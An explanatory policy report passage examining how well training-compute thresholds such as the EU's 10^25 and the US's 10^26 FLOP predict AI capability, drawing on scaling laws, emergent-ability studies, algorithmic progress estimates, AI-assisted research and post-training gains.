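Between the European threshold and the American one, the predicted loss falls by 0.032, or 1.7%. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.8% to 15.3%. The originally published constants give a fall of 0.047 for the same step, about 50% more. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had about 16 billion parameters. Both predicted falls are also much smaller than the 11% from the earlier law, which did not include a minimum loss and was based on even smaller models.

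The falls in loss shrink because compute can only reduce the part of the loss above the floor. At 10^25 FLOP that part is 0.095. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of what remains, so each fall is about two thirds the size of the last. A small fall in loss can make a large difference to a difficult task, so abilities don't necessarily improve by ever smaller amounts.

An official who knows only the compute can't use even this equation properly, because the loss also depends on how the developer divided the compute between model size and training data. DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with about the same compute, but Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the corrected equation, a well-balanced run could have matched Gopher's loss with roughly half the compute.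 Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which was more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher's average.

Asking developers to report their expected loss would produce figures that are hard to compare. As Kaplan and colleagues point out, the constants in their equations depend on how a developer splits text into tokens, and the loss depends on which text it uses as the test. A single developer, however, can train several small models on its own data, fit a curve and, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, estimate the improvement from a larger run before paying for it.

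### From loss to abilities

Governments care about loss only because models with a lower loss are usually more capable. This is true across many tests taken together, but a model with a lower loss can still do worse on a single test. Chinchilla was better than Gopher overall, but on the college mathematics questions of one exam it scored 32% and Gopher scored 37%. Some of that difference may be luck, since the exam has few questions on each subject.

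An ability may stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then improve quickly, which makes it harder to forecast. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, could do almost no three-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after which their scores rose sharply.

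A larger training run can also overturn a reasonable explanation for failure. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected a flaw in its basic design. Google's PaLM had the same general design and beat chance once its training compute reached 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, several times GPT-3's.

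The same cases show that abilities don't appear at a fixed amount of compute. LaMDA, another Google model, needed about 10^23 FLOP to do the arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with a fifth as much. On 14 other tasks, a medium-sized PaLM model beat chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA scored close to chance despite using more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. The abilities they list appear at anywhere from about 9 × 10^19 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a nearly 30,000-fold range, so a compute figure is a poor basis for a warning about any particular ability.

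### Does the way of scoring create the jumps?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model passes only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it passes about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it passes 12% of the time, at 95% it passes 36%, and at 99% it passes 82%. The model's accuracy on each step improves gradually, but its pass rate stays near zero for a long time and then climbs.

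"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in capability come from the way it is measured, using GPT-3's answers to arithmetic questions that had seemed to show a sudden jump. When the answers were scored by how many digits were wrong, instead of simply right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When the strict marking was kept but many more questions were added, even the small models scored above chance. The earlier tests had been too short to detect such low success rates. The paper also examined the abilities that others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

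This explanation gives governments only limited reassurance, because officials often care about the strict score. If shutting down a power station takes 20 steps, an intruder who completes only 19 fails. A sudden rise in the pass rate on such a task is therefore a sudden rise in danger, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. A forecaster could predict the rise from the success rates of a series of smaller models at each step. The developer may have those figures, but a notice that gives only the compute does not include them.

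Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists objected that this argument does not fully dispel the notion of emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, using two smooth scores as well as ordinary accuracy. All three scores began to improve only when the loss dropped below a certain level. If this pattern holds generally, loss would be a better warning sign than compute, because different models reach the same loss with different amounts of compute.

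*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a cleaner example. In an artificial retrieval task, a network has to follow a chain of references, and it needs a minimum number of layers to solve a chain of a given difficulty. This limit doesn't depend on the scoring rule, but it does depend on the network's depth, which can't be determined from a compute figure either.

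Researchers disagree about whether abilities really appear suddenly, but either way a forecaster needs to know more than the total number of training operations. The forecaster also needs to know the threshold at which jumps occur, if they are real, or how well smaller models do on the separate steps of a task, if the jumps come from strict scoring.

### Predicting test scores from compute

Researchers have also tried to predict scores from compute without deciding what causes the jumps. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), earlier studies could predict scores averaged over many tests, but scores on individual tasks were noisy. Averaging helps because some tasks may improve earlier than others.

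Scores on single tasks are harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined existing experiments and found no predictable law in most cases, even when the training and test data for the loss stayed the same. Some scores showed no trend, some fell before they rose, and others jumped. A law that worked in one setting could also fail in another. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes in its review of other work that accuracy often does follow a simple curve when a developer keeps its method fixed. It also notes that post-training leaves large differences between models with similar pre-training compute.

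A government receives notices from companies that use different data and methods, so it can't hold those factors constant. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto fitted a common scaling law to about 100 public models and had to allow for large differences in how efficiently each family of models turned compute into ability. Officials could make a similar adjustment once a company had released a few models, but they would have to guess for a new company or one that had changed its methods.

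### How much compute explains across models

The largest recent comparison, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compares each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam described above. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores among all the models, and 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers. In the full set, 47% of the variation remained unexplained after accounting for compute, developer and release period.

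They also report that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They got this figure by dividing the best models' scores into contributions from compute, shared progress, the developer and the particular model. Compute's share is large because the best model near the end of the period used, by their estimate, about 5,000 times as much compute as the best one near the start. The figure supports the view that large increases in compute drove progress over those years, but it doesn't mean that an official could use compute to predict 80–90% of the difference between two models released in the same month.

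Models with the same score can differ widely in training compute. Mertens and colleagues compared models after removing the effects of developer and release period, and found that those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. In their analysis, ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. At that rate, two models trained with the same compute but differing 41-fold in efficiency could score 35% and 65%.

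The gap in efficiency was even wider for a specific skill, growing from 41-fold to 186-fold on a set of difficult mathematics problems. This may be because some developers had worked especially hard on mathematics. Hacking or biology might show a similar pattern, since developers can also concentrate on those.

The study has two limitations that matter in late 2026. It left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data did not include the compute they use to do this. When the ten reasoning models in the data were added, the study found that progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The compute figures for many closed models are also outside estimates, but the main result held when the study dropped the models whose figures came from one such source.

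Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model a single score, like the one Anthropic calculated for Mythos Preview. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute and found a roughly straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute came with roughly the same gain. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each generation trained with a single method. Ten times the compute added 0.39 points on average, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 (1.60) to GPT-5 (2.65).

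The frontier was rising by about 0.55 points a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, larger runs would add about 0.23 points a year at the Llama average. More than half of the yearly gain would then come from other sources, mostly better methods. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 models and because the effect of compute was two thirds larger in one Llama generation than in another.

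Plots of capability against training compute can make compute seem more informative than it is. Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. Newer models have tended to use both more compute and better methods, so the methods explain part of the rise in capability. In a separate comparison, *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that newer models beat older ones trained with equal compute. That comparison left out many of the best models because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute they had used. The discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions the same lack of compute data, which is worst for recent closed models. A compute notice would cover those models, so governments have the least public evidence about the models for which they need it most.

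### Two runs that differ by a factor of three

Training compute can correlate strongly with capability over many orders of magnitude and still be a weak predictor of which of two similar runs will produce the more capable model. In the same way, height and age are closely related from birth to 18, but within one school class, a few months' difference in age is a weak predictor of who is taller. Frontier runs are close together like the children in that class. Their compute often differs by a factor of two or three, while the models in a scaling plot may differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

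We can use the 41-fold spread in efficiency to estimate roughly how closely capability follows compute. We assume that efficiency follows a bell curve with that spread on a logarithmic scale, and that each model's efficiency is independent of the others'. The table shows how often the model with more compute would then score higher when two models are compared. The last column gives the share of variation in ability that compute would explain in a group of models spread evenly across the same range.

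| Difference in compute | Chance that the larger run gives the better model | Variation explained within that range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 70% | 5% |
| 10 times | 87% | 17% |
| 100 times | 99% | 46% |
| 1,000 times | over 99.9% | 65% |

Only the range of compute differs between rows. The effect of compute on ability and the scatter among models stay the same. Over the wide range, the effect of compute is much larger than the scatter, but over the narrow range the scatter hides it.

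Suppose the best existing model used 10^26 FLOP and a company gives notice of a run with 3 × 10^26. By these figures, there is a 30% chance that the new model will be worse than a typical model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The chance that it will be worse than the best existing model is higher, since that model probably became the best partly because it was unusually efficient. A well-run company may do better, since it tests its methods on small models first and can abandon a run that disappoints. But the company may also be using the large run to make up for a weaker method, and an official can't tell from the notice whether it is.

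Even on average, tripling the compute adds only about 0.18 points on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, as much as the frontier gained in four months. The ten best models at the time were all within about 0.2 points of each other. A run that matches this average will therefore produce a better model, but hardly one that stands out as a jump. An official would need a much larger difference in compute, or some other information, to expect a rise clearly above the trend.

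The effect of compute may also be smaller among large models than these averages suggest. Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into two equal groups by training compute. They estimated that a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score of 50% to about 75% in the lower-compute group and to about 61% in the higher-compute group. This is weak evidence because each group contains only 61 models, but the higher-compute group is more like the training runs reported in notices. Caputo writes that several leading companies were reportedly disappointed by their biggest pre-training runs in late 2024, though researchers disagreed about whether the gains were slowing.

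### Hooker's critique and the case for a rough filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker notes that scaling laws predict loss reliably but are much less reliable for the tasks people care about. Small recent models also often outperform much larger older ones. Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, and recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using a risk index that combines several measures.

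Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also doubts the European threshold. The rule assumes that 10^25 FLOP meaningfully separates higher-risk systems from lower-risk ones and will continue to, and Ansari calls both assumptions problematic. Ansari notes that compute still appeals to governments because it is easier to detect, restrict and count than data, algorithms or finished models.

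Supporters of thresholds accept much of Hooker's argument but reply that compute doesn't need to predict capability accurately if it serves only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. A false alarm means only some paperwork and an evaluation for the developer.

The figures on scatter support both sides, because using a threshold as a filter and using it as an alarm depend on different comparisons. A filter at 10^26 FLOP mainly has to separate frontier models from the many models trained with a hundredth of that compute or less, and when the gap is that large, the larger run almost always produces the better model. An alarm has to identify which of several large runs will produce something new. Hooker's objection holds for this use, because those runs are too close in compute for the correlation to help.

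Hooker's argument also makes a compute threshold less reliable for models near it. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls below the American threshold and one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds it, but by the same rough figures the smaller run gives the better model about three times in ten. Such errors would probably be more frequent for a particular dangerous skill, as they would be in mathematics, where efficiency varies more and the figure rises to about 35%. A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but only until better methods let developers build equally capable ones with compute below the new threshold.

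## Better algorithms and the falling compute cost of a capability

A compute threshold stays fixed while developers find ways to train better models with the same amount of compute. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP dates from October 2023. With the methods of December 2026, a developer can use that much compute to train a better model than anyone could have trained with it in 2023, or can match the 2023 result with less. Estimates of the compute needed to match it range from about a quarter of the original amount to less than a thousandth.

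### How researchers measure the gains

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers express it as a multiplier. If a new method takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP with the old method, the multiplier is 2. Effective compute is the actual training compute times this multiplier, which is the amount the older method would have needed. A run of 10^26 FLOP with methods 20 times as efficient as a base year's has an effective compute of 2 × 10^27 FLOP relative to that year.

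Few developers retrain an old model with new methods just to measure how much less compute it needs, so researchers mostly infer the rate of improvement from the models that companies happen to have released. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways of doing this. In the simpler one, researchers pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it, and measure how fast the required compute fell. With only a few models, the result can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction repeated every month, the required compute would fall about 240-million-fold in a year.

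The other way is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let its error terms shrink over time:

L = E + (A / N^a) × e^(−p(Y − Y0)) + (B / D^b) × e^(−q(Y − Y0))

Y is the year a model appeared and Y0 is a base year. The rates p and q describe how quickly better methods reduce the errors due to limited model size and limited text. A later model behaves like an older one with more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D). Because compute is about 6 × N × D, the two gains multiply. If better methods double both effective parameters and effective tokens every 16 months, effective compute doubles every eight months.

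Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and on an older standard collection of text. They tried about 90 versions and kept one that predicted held-out models well. They found that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, and over those years growth in compute improved models more than growth in efficiency did.

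The equation assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given time, which is untrue. If the developers with the best methods also tend to use the most compute, fitting the equation can misattribute the effect of better methods to compute, or the reverse. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

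### Better data and larger runs

Most later estimates are higher. An Epoch AI article lists studies from 2025 with central estimates between 3-fold and 20-fold a year. The article's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. It also gives a reason to doubt figures that high. A 10-fold yearly gain over the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, and the two models' designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that.

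Better training data is probably part of the reason that reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, credits data with most of the gains, but notes signs that new network designs and training methods had begun to contribute more. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the two separate reductions multiplied.

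The paper suggests that data quality may matter less for a large model, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. A small model has little room, so its developer has to choose the text carefully. The paper also notes that much research on model design made very large runs possible, by stopping them from breaking down or running out of memory, without saving any operations.

The compute saved by a better algorithm also depends on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the removals less than doubled the compute needed. They also compared the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer needed about an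 eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest loss, but only a 29th to reach a lower loss, which takes a bigger run.

When they extended these curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the gains since 2012 came to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the switch to Transformers and the better balance between parameters and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues worked out in 2022. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

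The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reaches a similarly low figure from a single example, though its author admits to having no experience training language models. The example is nanochat, a small open model that matched GPT-2 seven years later at about a 600th of the cost. The post suggests a rough split of this reduction into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from software that uses the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning methods and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of computing operations, by a combined 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

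### What became of 10^26

If the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, it halves 4.75 times in the 38 months from October 2023 to December 2026. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would need 10^26 ÷ 2^4.75, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, at the end. The table repeats the calculation for two slower rates and a faster one.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | FLOP needed in December 2026 | Date when 10^25 was or will be enough |
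|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 2.4 × 10^25 | November 2028 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 9.5 × 10^24 | November 2026 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | January 2026 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 6.8 × 10^22 | October 2024 |

At three of the four rates, a developer can now match the smallest model that the American order covered without crossing even the European threshold. This is somewhat uncertain, because the confidence interval of Ho and colleagues runs from 5 to 14 months per halving. If the compute needed halves every 14 months, the developer would still need 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and would have to notify the European Commission. If it halves every five months, about 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough.

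All four rows depend on one rate applying at every scale and continuing after the period in which researchers measured it. Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to question this. Developers had already adopted both big changes by October 2023. A company that only trained ever larger Transformers after that would gain more and more over an LSTM of the same size, but nothing over a Transformer from 2023. In one comparison, the measured progress was 63% a year against LSTMs and zero against ordinary Transformers. For a threshold set in 2023, only the second figure matters. But the study did not measure improvements in data or reinforcement learning, which have certainly continued since. The drift since 2023 therefore depends mostly on these improvements, which researchers have measured less than other kinds of progress.

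At the eight-month rate, a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026, just below the American threshold, would be equivalent to a run of 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP with the algorithms of October 2023, or 24 times the threshold. Even if the 2023 order were still in force, officials would get no notice of it.

To hold the threshold at a fixed level of capability, a government would have to cut it tenfold about every 27 months at the eight-month rate, every year at the fastest rate in the table, and every five years at the slowest. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission update the threshold, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for automatic adjustment. Any formula would be a guess at present, because the fastest and slowest rates in the table lead to thresholds that differ 350-fold after only three years. Some proposals would raise the thresholds instead. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise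 the European one to 10^26, and the FRONTIER Act would allow the American one to be raised but not lowered.

### Cheaper old abilities and better new ones

A developer can use a more efficient method to save money or to build a better model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the first result the access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the second the performance effect, in which each developer gets better performance from the same budget. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which described the same effects for training data.

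Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement halves every eight months, and three developers can do training runs of up to 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. Today only the first can build a model with this ability. The second will be able to after 27 months and the third after 53. After 27 months, the first developer can use the same 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods.

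When the second and third developers reach the old ability, there is no jump at the frontier, because the best AI systems are no better than before. Officials may still worry, because three companies (or three governments) now have an ability that only one had, and neither newcomer's training run came near the American threshold. But officials did have a warning of sorts, because the first developer built such a model 27 months earlier, and testing it then would have shown them what was going to spread. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this interval to prepare defenses. Testers can use a compute notice as a filter to find the first model.

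The first developer's next model does move the frontier, but here the notice is much less useful. The developer would report 10^26 for both models, although the second has ten times the effective compute of the first. An official could tell them apart only by knowing how much the company's methods had improved, which is among its most closely guarded secrets.

Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors in compute to keep discovering new abilities first, since any published improvement helps them as much as it helps their smaller rivals. They allow for exceptions where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, because others can catch up once the leaders have little left to improve. They also expect the leaders to keep raising their spending, so frontier models would continue to come from runs well above any fixed threshold. That prediction looks less certain now that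 Anthropic has disclosed how many of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not overtake them through efficiency alone. Efficiency gains that grow with the size of the training run favor the company with the larger run. The leaders can also copy published ideas, and they have the compute to test their own. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's earlier o1. R1 followed o1 within months, at perhaps a tenth of the compute and below the European threshold. The access effect was much faster here than the 27 months in the example, but OpenAI still had its model first.

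### Gradual gains and sudden ones

If methods improve at a steady pace, the improvement is already part of the capability trend, and officials can allow for it even though it doesn't appear in any notice. But a sudden improvement could lift one company's next model well above the trend without any change in training compute.

We can't tell from the yearly rates which of these is more common. Ho and colleagues built a constant rate of improvement into their equation, so the smooth curve is an assumption. They also tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed, and some fitted almost as well.

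In a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that every frontier company regularly finds improvements worth about 1.2-fold in compute, sometimes 2-fold, and occasionally 10-fold. The post suggests that some of these gains may really be hardware gains counted twice. Taking the sizes at face value, we can convert them into time using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which ten times the compute was worth about 0.39 points and a year of frontier progress about 0.55. A 1.2-fold improvement is then worth about three weeks of frontier progress, a 2-fold one about two and a half months, and a 10-fold one about eight and a half months.

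Nobody outside the company would notice the first of these. The last would be slightly larger than the seven-month lead over the trend that Epoch AI measured for Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, and a company could achieve it without increasing the compute figure in its notice.

Small improvements can also reach the public all at once, because a company normally applies them together in its next model. Twelve separate 1.2-fold gains would multiply to almost 9-fold, though the actual total would probably be smaller. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total gain over an LSTM was 7.9-fold, while the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold.

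Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been "more punctuated than smooth", with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design. Such changes are less of a problem for compute notices when their benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues also find that the Transformer's advantage was modest in the small models of the time and grew as developers built larger ones. A developer needs a large training run to get the full benefit of an invention like this, so a threshold has a fair chance of catching it. Notices are more likely to miss inventions that give most of their benefit at once, at whatever size the developer already uses. Reasoning models may be the best recent example. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to them was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although they also cost much more to run.

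### How much compute an invention needs

If the final training run doesn't reveal a better method, officials might look for signs of it in the earlier experiments that produced it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how large such experiments have been. It lists 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

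The experiments used far less compute than the thresholds. All the models in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or one part in 2.5 million of the American threshold, and were trained on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements needed a negligible number of operations. These were mostly faster ways to do the same mathematics, so the researchers didn't need to train a whole model to know that the result would be the same. Some improvements still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many processors, used almost no operations, but its developers tested it on hardware capable of 5 × 10^16 operations per second.

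Barnett then asked which of the 36 could have appeared under strict limits on research compute. About half could have appeared under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019. A cap of eight H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, gives about the same result. To get notice of experiments this small, an official would have to collect reports from university departments and hobbyists, and could not tell from the reports which experiment mattered.

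These figures probably understate the compute this research used. Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later tests at larger scale. The list also omits post-training and the secret methods of closed developers, which work at the largest scale. Excluding the nine cases that used negligible compute, the compute behind a new improvement rose about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median in 2028 will be about 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to roughly 1,000 H100s. Few organizations could use that much without a cloud company noticing, though it would still be only a hundredth of the American threshold.

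A developer also has to test whether an idea still works in a large model before using it in a frontier training run. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that the best ideas may look unimpressive in a small test. Reports of research compute could therefore capture this later testing, and might show that a company had suddenly begun to use a lot of compute for experiments. They would be poor at revealing the original idea, and officials would still have to ask what the experiments had found.

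### AI systems that do the research

The pace of algorithmic progress has so far depended on how many good researchers work on it and how much compute they have for experiments. AI systems now do part of this work, and two recent pieces of evidence suggest very different estimates of how much AI adds.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which AI models had to invent a training method on their own. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, which the models had never seen and in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The tested models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. This was an early version of the test and covered only one method, but it suggests that the models were still far from replacing the people who come up with such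 ideas.

The other evidence comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the combined test score of the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about test difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. If so, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

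Forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their predictions earlier because of this estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 an AI system will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic judged in April that Mythos Preview had not reached that threshold, and in November the company said only that it might pass it imminently.

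Both results can be right. Epoch AI tested whether a model can have a good new idea without help. METR measured the output of a whole company, where people can choose the ideas and leave much of the coding and testing to AI. This can speed up a company a great deal before its models invent anything important. METR's figure is for test scores, not compute efficiency, so it can't simply replace the rates in the table above.

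METR examined training compute, hiring, data and algorithms as possible causes of the faster progress, and concluded that a change in the growth of training compute could not explain it. The public version of the report leaves out the evidence for this conclusion, so outsiders cannot check it. If the conclusion is correct, one of the leading developers roughly doubled its pace of progress while its training compute grew much as before, and a government that watched only the size of the developer's training runs would have had no reason to expect the speedup.

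A lasting acceleration would also make any fixed threshold outdated sooner. If methods improved twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would halve every four months. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach in December 2026 would take 10^25 by January 2028. That is about a year earlier than at the estimated rate, and possibly before a legislature had finished debating a new threshold.

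## Capability added after the main training run

Better methods often reach the public in newly trained models, but a developer can also improve a model after training it. The developer can fine-tune the weights, apply reinforcement learning, use the model to train another model, or add better software around it without changing the weights. Many of these steps use less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so one of them could produce a jump in capability while barely changing the model's FLOP total.

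### Post-training gains measured in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed such improvements in terms of training compute, the unit that compute thresholds use. For each technique, they looked for published results in which a model using it did at least as well as a larger model without it. They called the ratio between the two models' training compute the compute-equivalent gain, the same kind of multiplier as the one for algorithmic progress.

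One example is Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and one other tool. The original training took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP and the fine-tuning about 10^19, less than a thousandth as much. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which had taken 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer did not improve significantly at translation, even with the translator.

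Most of the techniques gave more than a 5-fold gain on some test, and several gave more than 20-fold. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human examples and ratings, gained more than 3,900-fold at following instructions but nothing on many other language tests. The extra training took about 0.31% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Taken at face value, a 20-fold gain would let a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26 FLOP on the tasks concerned. Fine-tuning would add perhaps 0.1% to the first model's training compute, leaving the total at about half the European threshold.

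These estimates are rough and now three years old. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers, could often calculate only a lower bound, and did not know how the gains would change in larger models. When they checked chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step) on more recent models, the gains were smaller. Developers now use most of these techniques routinely, so a company probably can't get the same 20-fold gain again. Many of the gains were also narrow, whereas more pre-training tends to improve a model's skills generally. For an official worried about one dangerous skill, though, a technique that improves only that skill is enough to cause the problem.

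### What each method changes

Fine-tuning takes as much compute per token as pre-training, so that compute belongs in the total, but fine-tuning uses far fewer tokens. One of the more compute-intensive cases in the survey used about 10% of the original training compute to fine-tune a model on carefully cleaned scientific text. The gain was about 5-fold on general science tests and more than 67-fold on mathematics.

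Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can check, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or writing programs that must pass a set of tests. The model tries each task many times, so generating the attempts can take more compute than training on them. If the developer keeps one attempt in ten, it uses about 20 FLOP per parameter on generation for every token it trains on, and 6 on training.

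Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do tasks that it previously could not do, however long it was allowed to reason. Such an ability could qualify as a capability jump, and it would come from the later training rather than the run whose compute the developer originally counted.

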